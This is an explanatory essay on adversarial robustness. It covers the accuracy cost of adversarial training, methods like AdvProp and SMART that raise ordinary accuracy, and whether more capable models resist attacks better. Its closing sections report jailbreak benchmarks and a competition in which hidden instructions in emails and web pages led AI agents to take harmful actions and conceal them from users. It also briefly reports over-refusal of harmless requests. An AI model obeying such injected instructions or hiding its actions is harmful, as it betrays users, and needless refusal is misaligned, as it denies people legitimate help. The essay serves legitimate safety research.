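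Restrictions are also easier to enforce on a car than on a chatbot. An operator can remove a freeway from the car's map, but a chatbot's developer cannot exclude dangerous subjects in the same way, because users can raise them indirectly and in any wording. Waymo also owns every car it recalls, and it replaced the faulty school-bus software across its fleet in under two weeks. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot replace every copy, because anyone who downloaded them can keep running the old version.

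## What adversarial training costs in ordinary accuracy

Training image classifiers to withstand attacks usually lowers their accuracy on clean images, a bigger drawback than the little time Waymo's cars lose when they slow down for a construction zone that doesn't exist. Hendrycks argued in his exchange with Christiano that adversarial robustness research does not advance general capabilities because it lowers ImageNet accuracy. Researchers have since measured the loss in nearly two hundred models, but they disagree about whether it is unavoidable.

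### One strong clue and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the loss of ordinary accuracy with an artificial task. Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also receives d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

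If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore favours the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that much towards the wrong class moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of the classifier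 that relies on the average.

Combining the features more cleverly does not avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of 10,000 ordinary inputs right, and the strong feature is wrong in 500 of them. Since the classifier makes only 100 errors, it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of those 500 conflicts, or 80%. An attack makes the weak features misleading, so the 9,500 inputs with a correct strong feature now look like ordinary conflicts. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 of these inputs right. To reach 1,900, it must have made all 100 of its ordinary errors on conflicts, in which case it also fails on the other 500 attacked inputs, where every feature is misleading. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

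Tsipras and colleagues prove the general result. If the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

More training data would not help, because the task itself puts accuracy and robustness in conflict. Real images are not built this way, but the team found similar behaviour in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. As the classifiers used more of the weakly informative pixels, their clean accuracy rose and their robustness fell.

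### Setting the balance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this conflict into a setting that a developer can adjust. They split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two labels that an allowed change can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

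min_θ E_D [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(‖x′−x‖≤ε) L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image, f(x′) is its output for the attacked version, and L measures how much two answers differ. The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight 1/λ on the second term sets the balance, and when it is zero, the method is ordinary training. If the weight is enormous, the best solution is a useless model that gives every image the same label, because no attack can change its answer.

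Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of about 8/255:

| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Between the first two rows, robust accuracy rises about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost, but between the last two it rises only about one. On handwritten digits, which are easier to tell apart, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

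These rows compare robust models with one another. To measure the full loss of accuracy, a reader also needs the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. For a larger network, Zhang and colleagues report 95.3% after ordinary training and 84.9% after TRADES with a weight of 6, a loss of 10.4 percentage points.

### What 186 robust models gave up

Papers on robust models seldom give the accuracy of ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of ordinary models with that of all 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It uses several baselines. Some come from leaderboards of ordinary models: the best model, the median model, and the best one published by the year the robust model appeared. Another is an ordinary model with the same architecture,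 meaning the same arrangement and size of network.

The table gives averages. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In the second row, the limit on the attacker applies to the total change to the image instead of the largest change to any single pixel value.

| Images and attack budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
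|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The accuracy gap to the best ordinary model matters to a company choosing between products, but it overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. Part of the gap comes from the ordinary model's better architecture, so comparing models with the same architecture gives better evidence. Matching models by year instead barely changes the result, because the best ordinary models on these leaderboards appeared early, by 2020 for CIFAR and 2022 for ImageNet.

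For 94 of the 184 architecture matches, Bunzel could find no published ordinary accuracy for the exact network and used a related network as a proxy. For example, the baseline for the large WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably have scored higher after ordinary training, in which case the comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Some robust models also had extra training data, which would make the loss look even smaller.

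On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to err in the other direction. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the baseline for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so the CIFAR-10 number may have been used by mistake. WideResNet-28-10, another large network, has a CIFAR-100 baseline of 80.75%, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from the ten exact matches is a safer estimate.

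Bunzel counts two robust models that are more accurate than their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and one by 0.39 on ImageNet, and elsewhere reports a third that is more accurate by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 comparisons use proxy baselines. Among exact matches for that budget, every robust model is less accurate than its baseline by at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet comparison doesn't use a proxy, but many of Bunzel's ImageNet baselines come from original training recipes that developers have since improved, so they are easier to beat.

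Measuring one network before and after adversarial training avoids the matching problem and also shows a loss of ordinary accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that adversarial training raised an 85-million-parameter image model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 41.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 96.3% to 85.0%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 22 percentage points.

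Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy less than it used to. The ten most robust of the 98 models in the first row of the table average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98. Gao's claim that robustness and accuracy compete is therefore well supported for a given network and training method, but less so for the field as a whole, where researchers have raised both.

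### Whether the cost is inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that nothing in standard image collections makes the loss of accuracy necessary. They measured the difference between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different categories differed by 0.212, while attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031. The other three collections they checked had similar gaps, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

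If different categories are always at least 2r apart, an attacker who changes an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own category than to any other. A classifier that always chose the nearest category would be right on every image, attacked or not. This argument doesn't apply to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because its two classes overlap.

However, the ideal classifier has to know every image that could belong to each category. A real one has to learn from a sample, which current methods fail to do well. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of new ones. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, helped. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust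 accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The best ordinary model still scored 96.7%, and on CIFAR-10 a gap of more than seven points remained.

Later methods have made similar progress. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, use weaker attacks on training images that already lie close to a decision boundary, and encourage the network's internal response to change smoothly as an attack grows. Compared with conventional adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. Bunzel's baseline for the same network after ordinary training is 93.0%, so clean accuracy is still more than nine points lower. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, reported gains in both scores from a related method. They attribute the lost accuracy to training that pushes the network too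 hard to ignore the attacker's changes. On a similar network, the newer method beat theirs by only 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy.

Researchers preserved more ordinary accuracy in visual place recognition, in which a robot or vehicle works out where it is by finding the most similar picture in a database. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, found that invisible changes of 1/255 reduced the success rate of two leading models to almost zero. Conventional adversarial training restored one model's success rate to 46% under attacks of 2/255, but lowered its average success on unattacked pictures from 84% to 62%. The team's own method also penalises the model when its description of an unattacked picture differs from the original model's. This method achieved the same robustness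 to attacks of 2/255 and kept success on unattacked pictures at 72%, but did nine points worse than conventional training under attacks of 4/255.

Kira and colleagues also trained a copy without any attacks, a control that most such comparisons lack. It lost up to 6.5 points on unattacked pictures, so some of the loss that seems to come from robustness comes from retraining a good model at all. Their method lost 1.6 points for one model and 2.5 for the other on one set of city pictures, but 17 to 24 points on two collections with large changes in season and lighting, which differed most from the training data. In that experiment, the models gained protection against an attacker but lost some of the other kind of robustness, the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

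Yang and colleagues are probably right that a robust and fully accurate classifier of these images could exist. But Bunzel measured the accuracy lost with existing methods, and a developer who wants a robust image classifier today should expect to lose several points of accuracy.

### Language models

These figures are for images and may not carry over to text, because a language model has no single clean accuracy and a jailbreak has no budget ε. The loss in ordinary performance could also be smaller for text. Tsipras's robust classifier has to give up weak clues on every input, while a chatbot that learns to refuse disguised harmful requests may be able to answer everything else as before. Adversarial training barely reduced the ordinary performance of Redwood's injury classifier, but that was one narrow filter with modest gains in robustness, so it gives little idea of how much stronger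 protection would reduce performance. Safeguards on general-purpose chatbots can also cause problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as refusals of harmless requests.

### Which attackers the lost accuracy stops

Losing ten points of accuracy may be worthwhile if it stops a serious attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that defences against small perturbations stop such attacks. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no compelling example.

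Spammers compose their images from scratch, so nobody has an original to compare them with. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Attackers in these cases might welcome a subtle method, but they can use a crude one if it fails.

The best-known example in the literature is a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. An attacker trying to cause a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car needs to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues write that a classifier "does not seem obviously desirable" if it resists imperceptible changes but does worse on unaltered signs.

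The mathematical budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes many pixel values by large amounts and so falls outside the usual budget. A defence can therefore meet its specification and still fail against changes like this.

The same objection applies to the place-recognition work. It assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can alter the digital image from a robot's camera, but only by changing each pixel value slightly. An attacker with that much access could often replace the whole image.

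Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons unrelated to security to study small perturbations. Studying them also has limited value for security. A system that withstands every attack must withstand small perturbations too, so failure against them shows that the harder problem remains unsolved, although success shows much less.

### From a cost in accuracy to a claim about safety

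Hendrycks's evidence supports part of his conclusion. Standard adversarial training will not produce the most accurate image classifier, so this work is not a shortcut to that kind of capability. But the argument covers only methods that lower ordinary accuracy, and does not apply to methods such as AdvProp, which trains on attacked images to raise it.

A method that lowers ordinary accuracy is not necessarily safety research. Training on randomly mislabelled photographs would also lower accuracy, and nobody would call that safety research. Work can fail to advance capabilities without reducing any serious risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test is whether work improves safety relative to capabilities, so meeting it requires evidence that the work has reduced some danger.

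Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur, how much harm they do and what kind they are. In figures from Wang, Ding and Wang, ordinary training gave 96.3% accuracy on clean inputs and zero under attack, while adversarial training gave 85.0% and 41.2%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm only when more than about 21% of inputs are attacks. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the threshold falls to about one input in 370. Both thresholds assume that attackers stay within the perturbation limit. If they switch to a crude attack that defeats both models, adversarial training gives no protection but still lowers clean accuracy by eleven points.

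In this experiment, robustness to small attacks did not reduce accidents, though the 2021 agenda hoped it might. On heavily corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images, Wang, Ding and Wang report 77.0% accuracy for the original model and 69.6% for the adversarially trained one. Corruption lowered the robust model's accuracy by fewer points, but its accuracy on uncorrupted images was so much lower that it still made more mistakes on the corrupted ones.

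The loss of accuracy can reduce the safety benefit of adversarial training by discouraging people from using it. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs, so its designers may choose a more accurate classifier over a robust one. They want to eliminate the loss so that people adopt robust models. If they succeed against attacks that matter, the work will protect more people, but nobody will be able to defend it as safety research on the ground that it lowers accuracy.

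## Robustness methods that improve ordinary performance

In 2019, researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University used adversarial training to raise a model's ordinary accuracy instead of its resistance to attack. Their method, AdvProp, set an ImageNet record for models trained without extra data. Researchers in natural language processing reported similar gains the same year. These results are the best experimental evidence for counting robustness work as capabilities research.

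### How AdvProp works

Most image networks of the period used batch normalisation, which adjusts the internal signals, called features, that a network computes from an image. For each feature, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another.

This may work badly when a batch mixes clean and attacked images. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. The mixed batch has an average of 2, so after the subtraction the clean images centre on −1 and the attacked ones on +1, and the later layers have to cope with both. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed this mismatch for the usual loss of accuracy. They gave the network a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary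 set for attacked ones, while both kinds of image share all the other layers. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network through its auxiliary layers to make an attacked copy of each image.
3. Run the clean images through the main layers and the attacked copies through the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and adjust the network to reduce the total.

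After training, the developer deletes the auxiliary layers, so every test image goes through the main ones.

AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B8, the largest network in the study, from 84.8% to 85.5%. That beat a model that had 9.4 times as many parameters and was trained on 3.5 billion extra images from Instagram. The smaller EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.7 points on ImageNet and 7 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers.

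The separate layers determined whether training on attacked images helped or hurt ResNet-50, an older network. Training on clean and attacked images with shared normalisation lowered its accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp raised it to 77.1%. Separate layers mattered much less for EfficientNet-B7, which rose from 84.5% to 85.1% with shared layers and to 85.2% with separate ones. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because large networks can handle both kinds of image at once and because their attacks were mild, changing each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, where earlier studies had allowed 16.

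Later work questions the explanation based on averages. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, used the two-set design with heavily distorted photographs instead of attacked ones. Separate averages and standard deviations alone did not help. Accuracy rose only when each set also had its own learned multipliers and additions, and the gain was 0.2 points. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) also rejects the original explanation and proposes that clean and attacked images are better understood as two tasks. On that view, AdvProp works because it gives the network a few settings specific to each task.

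### Where the robustness goes

A network with two sets of layers can be accurate or robust, depending on which set the user switches on. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 with two such sets against strong attacks. It classified 79.3% of clean images correctly with the main layers on, slightly more than an ordinary network did. With the auxiliary layers on, it classified 38.3% of attacked images correctly, almost as many as a network trained only on attacked images.

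*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) criticizes AdvProp because users don't know in advance whether an image is an attack, so they have to choose one set of normalization layers for all images. Keeping EfficientNet-B7's auxiliary layers for protection would lower its accuracy on clean images from 85.2% to 83.3%. AdvProp therefore avoids the usual loss of accuracy by discarding the part of the network most likely to resist attacks.

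### What Fast AdvProp changed

AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. For each image, its five-step attack takes five passes through the network, and training on the clean and attacked versions takes two more. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation to the level of ordinary training. They attacked only 20% of the images, in a single step, and reused the attack's calculations to train the network. To offset the remaining extra computation, they cut training from 105 passes through the data to 87.

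Fast AdvProp removed most of the accuracy gain along with the extra computation. In the paper's tests, the original AdvProp raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, but Fast AdvProp raised it to only 76.5%. ResNet-101 did not improve on ordinary images, though it became more accurate on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. Likewise, in object detection the standard score stayed at 35.8 while the score on corrupted images rose from 17.6 to 19.0.

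### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to another task for which they have less data. They can keep the network fixed and train a simple classifier on its features, or they can retrain the whole network. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 12 such tasks:

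| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Network fixed, average of 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| Network fixed, CIFAR-100 only | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Whole network retrained, average of 12 tasks | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Whole network retrained, CIFAR-100 only | 86.2% | 89.2% |

The robust networks did better on average even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. But with the network fixed, more than half of the average gain came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures for the other tasks to that size and enlarged them again, the results were much like those on CIFAR. Robust networks may do better on coarse pictures because they have learned to ignore fine detail, which such pictures lack. After full retraining, which usually gives better results, the average gain was only 0.7 points.

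Still, the finding weakens Hendrycks's case for using ImageNet accuracy as the main measure of general capability in vision, because that case rests on how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other tasks. In one of Salman and colleagues' comparisons, adversarial training lowered a network's ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8%, but after both versions were adapted to CIFAR-10, the robust one scored 97.3% and the standard one 96.1%.

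### Language models

Language models convert each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can change these numbers slightly, which is not possible with the words themselves. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) attacks the embeddings while fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further for a particular task. It changes them in several small steps and trains on the average of the results. No user could type such an attack, and Zhu and colleagues said they were studying performance on new examples, not security.

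FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests. It raised the score of the larger RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied essentially the TRADES objective to embeddings, penalizing any change in the model's answer under attack. That objective lowers accuracy on photographs. SMART allowed only tiny perturbations and added a second penalty that keeps each update from changing the model's answers too much. A system combining SMART with training on several tasks scored 89.9 on GLUE, compared with 89.7 for Google's T5, which has about 30 times as many parameters.

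### Robustness or regularisation

Regularisation is any technique that keeps a model from memorising its training examples, so that it does better on new ones. Training on attacked examples could act as regularisation without making the model harder to attack. Much of the evidence supports this explanation.

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART with parts removed. On RTE, a test with only 2,500 training examples, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. It still reached 70.8% without the adversarial penalty, so the other penalty was enough for nearly all of the gain. On MNLI, a similar test with 393,000 training examples, SMART raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but by only 0.3 without the adversarial penalty. The adversarial penalty therefore contributed something on MNLI that the other penalty could not replace, though the total gain was much smaller than on RTE.

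Zhu and colleagues link FreeLB's better scores to its greater stability under small changes to the embeddings, but their measurements do not always support this link. On a test of grammatical judgement, conventional adversarial training raised the score from 69.9 to 70.8 while making the model about 20 times more sensitive to such changes. On a test of recognising paraphrases, FreeLB cut sensitivity by about two-thirds, yet accuracy fell slightly.

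Random distortions of images can improve accuracy as much as attacks do. Altering existing examples to make extra training data is called data augmentation. Merchant and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with lightly altered pictures in the main stream and various heavier alterations in the auxiliary one. Attacked pictures and pictures with random noise both gave 95.2% accuracy. AugMix, which was designed for corrupted images and blends several altered copies of a picture, gave 95.7%. RandAugment, which applies random rotations, colour changes and similar edits, gave 96.3%. Attacks were among the least useful alterations in this experiment.

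Mei and colleagues found that AdvProp gave higher ImageNet accuracy with a one-step attack than with a five-step attack, 77.5% against 77.0%, but less robustness to corruption. If robustness were causing the higher accuracy, the two should have risen together.

The largest networks are an exception. EfficientNet-B7 gained slightly more from stronger attacks, and it gained 0.9 points from AdvProp, compared with 0.5 from AutoAugment, a leading augmentation method. Regularisation also doesn't easily explain the transfer results. The robust networks did worse on new ImageNet pictures, so adversarial training must have changed what they learned instead of just reducing memorisation.

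The gains therefore differ in kind as well as size. AdvProp, FreeLB and SMART raised ordinary scores, probably in large part through regularisation. Salman and colleagues' networks transferred better, and Fast AdvProp mostly improved performance under mild shifts such as blur and noise. Only the improvements in ordinary scores and transfer clearly count as gains in general capability.

### Whether Hendrycks's condition was met

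Hendrycks wrote that safety researchers should stop working on adversarial robustness if it became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy. Robustness methods provided a useful refinement but did not meet this condition, though AdvProp briefly came close. The previous record without extra data was 84.5%. Enlarging the network added 0.3 points, and AdvProp added another 0.7. But moving from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B7, a bigger network with a better design, had already added nearly eight points. By 2022 the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison had reached about 91%, and larger models and far more data had become the main route to higher accuracy.

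These methods look even less important for current frontier models. There is no public evidence that leading developers used any of them to raise the ordinary scores of their 2025 or 2026 models, though they publish few details of their training. Large language models generally do not use batch normalisation, which AdvProp modifies. They are also trained on much of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it than a model trained repeatedly on the 2,500 examples of RTE. Developers do train language models on attacks, but usually to strengthen safeguards.

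Hendrycks's condition also treats the whole field as one, while AdvProp shows that the same attack can be used to improve either robustness or accuracy. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as Dan H, he makes the narrower claim that robustness to some kinds of automatic attack seems separable from general capabilities. This fits the two-set networks well. A developer who keeps the auxiliary layers gets protection but lower accuracy, while one who keeps the main layers gets a better classifier but little reason to expect protection. The AdvProp team wanted accuracy from the start, so an exodus of safety researchers in 2019 would not have stopped them, although they relied on an attack that robustness researchers had developed earlier.

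## Whether more capable models are more robust

AdvProp used attacks to make models better at ordinary tasks. Conversely, models that get better at ordinary tasks may become harder to attack, even if nobody tries to protect them. If so, safety researchers would have little reason to work on robustness, because companies are already improving their models as fast as they can.

### Ranking the same models twice

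Ren and colleagues looked for a link by ranking models by capability and again by their results on each safety benchmark. For capability, they took 26 chat models and 12 standard benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' results had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then combined each model's results into one score:

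score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while the far larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

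The capabilities correlation measures how closely the safety ranking follows the capability ranking. It is a Spearman correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give a value near zero.

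The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. Their robustness results were:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
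| AdvGLUE | GLUE questions with changes that fooled older models | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | GLUE questions with stronger changes, tuned to newer models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Disguised harmful requests that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Disguised harmful requests that a language model wrote | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with added text from an automatic search | −28.4% | −9.2% |
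| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | – |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Small changes computed for each model, up to 8/255 | −41.8% | – |

More capable models clearly did better on the altered questions and the hard photographs. They did no better on jailbreaks, and possibly a little worse. With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 39% in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations is that strong.

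By this measure, jailbreak resistance is more distinct from general capability than some work usually called alignment. For example, MT-Bench, which scores how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a capabilities correlation of 78.7%.

### Why old attacks get easier

ANLI and AdvGLUE are collections of inputs that fooled particular models, such as BERT. A newer model has different weaknesses, so most of these inputs are no more than awkward sentences to it, and a more capable model handles awkward sentences correctly more often. The attacks in AdvGLUE hardly changed what the test measures, since the attacked questions had a capabilities correlation of 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the original GLUE questions.

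An attacker who can search each new model for weak points doesn't depend on the old ones. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to an input, and each has an independent 1% chance of fooling a new model. A test that uses one change chosen years ago has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who tries all 1,000 will almost certainly find one. If each change is ten times less likely to fool the next model, the old change has only a 0.1% chance of working, but the search still has a 63% chance. The fixed test would therefore make the problem look nearly solved, even though the attacker's success rate had fallen by only about a third.

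Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between static tests and dynamic attacks explains much of their table. That explanation fits the image results, because the gradient attack is generated anew for each model, but it fits the jailbreak results less well, because all three sets of jailbreaks were also fixed. They came from a published collection of attacks meant to transfer between models.

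A likelier reason for the jailbreak results is that jailbreak tests measure whether a model avoids giving harmful help, whereas ANLI measures whether it understands a question. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a weak model may pass because it can't give a useful answer.

The format of the test may also matter. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Model rankings were more similar between benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Models choose from a few labels on ANLI but write free answers on a jailbreak test, so format could explain some of the gap between the two.

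Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. Models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too, so a higher refusal score may reflect general caution rather than better judgement about which requests are dangerous.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had specified in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Only 33 searched for new ways to trigger a known risk. A company can therefore report steady progress on published robustness tests while a determined attacker succeeds nearly as often as before.

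### From a correlation to the effect of research

The −41.8% correlation for gradient attacks can't show whether ordinary models become more robust as they improve, because all 63 image models it covers had already gone through adversarial training. Nearly all ordinary models would score close to zero under such an attack, leaving little to rank. The negative correlation may largely reflect how much accuracy on ordinary images each developer chose to give up for protection.

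A correlation across models also doesn't show what a research project would achieve. If a new defence made every model resist 20% more attacks, the order of the models and the correlation would stay the same, even though everyone would be safer. Nor does a high correlation mean that research on the problem must raise general capability. For example, taller children know more words because they are older, but teaching a child words doesn't make the child taller.

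Ren and colleagues argue that if high correlations mean larger models will solve a safety problem anyway, researchers should move to problems that will persist. They say effort can also go elsewhere if a widely adopted defence makes robustness rise with scale.

This advice could backfire if the companies with the most capable models also train hardest against attacks. Robustness would then rise with capability because of robustness research, and researchers who took the correlation as a reason to stop that research would end the work that was producing the gains. Testing whether capability itself improves robustness requires models that differ in capability but have had similar safety training.

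### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the comparison with models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, and gave each model 50 forbidden requests in three published disguises. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was near zero (+0.08). Capability did predict success on 40 ordinary tasks for conversational agents, with a correlation of +0.60.

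The jailbreak correlation rose to +0.34 when the team expanded the comparison to 41 models, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. Either the increase or the original near-zero result could be due to chance. Results from small groups of models can be misleading. Two of the safety tests used by Wang, Han and colleagues appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

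The developer seems to matter more than the capability score. Among developers with at least three models in the study, differences between companies accounted for more than half of the variation in jailbreak safety that remained after adjusting for capability. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same GPQA score, about 50%, but in a separate test of prompt injection, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of injections in its valid runs and Llama-3.3-70B resisted 31%.

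*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that gave attackers more freedom. Its 464 participants hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. An attack generally succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Of about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, 8,648 succeeded.

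Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 of them for an even chance of success against Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually find it harder, because participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger.

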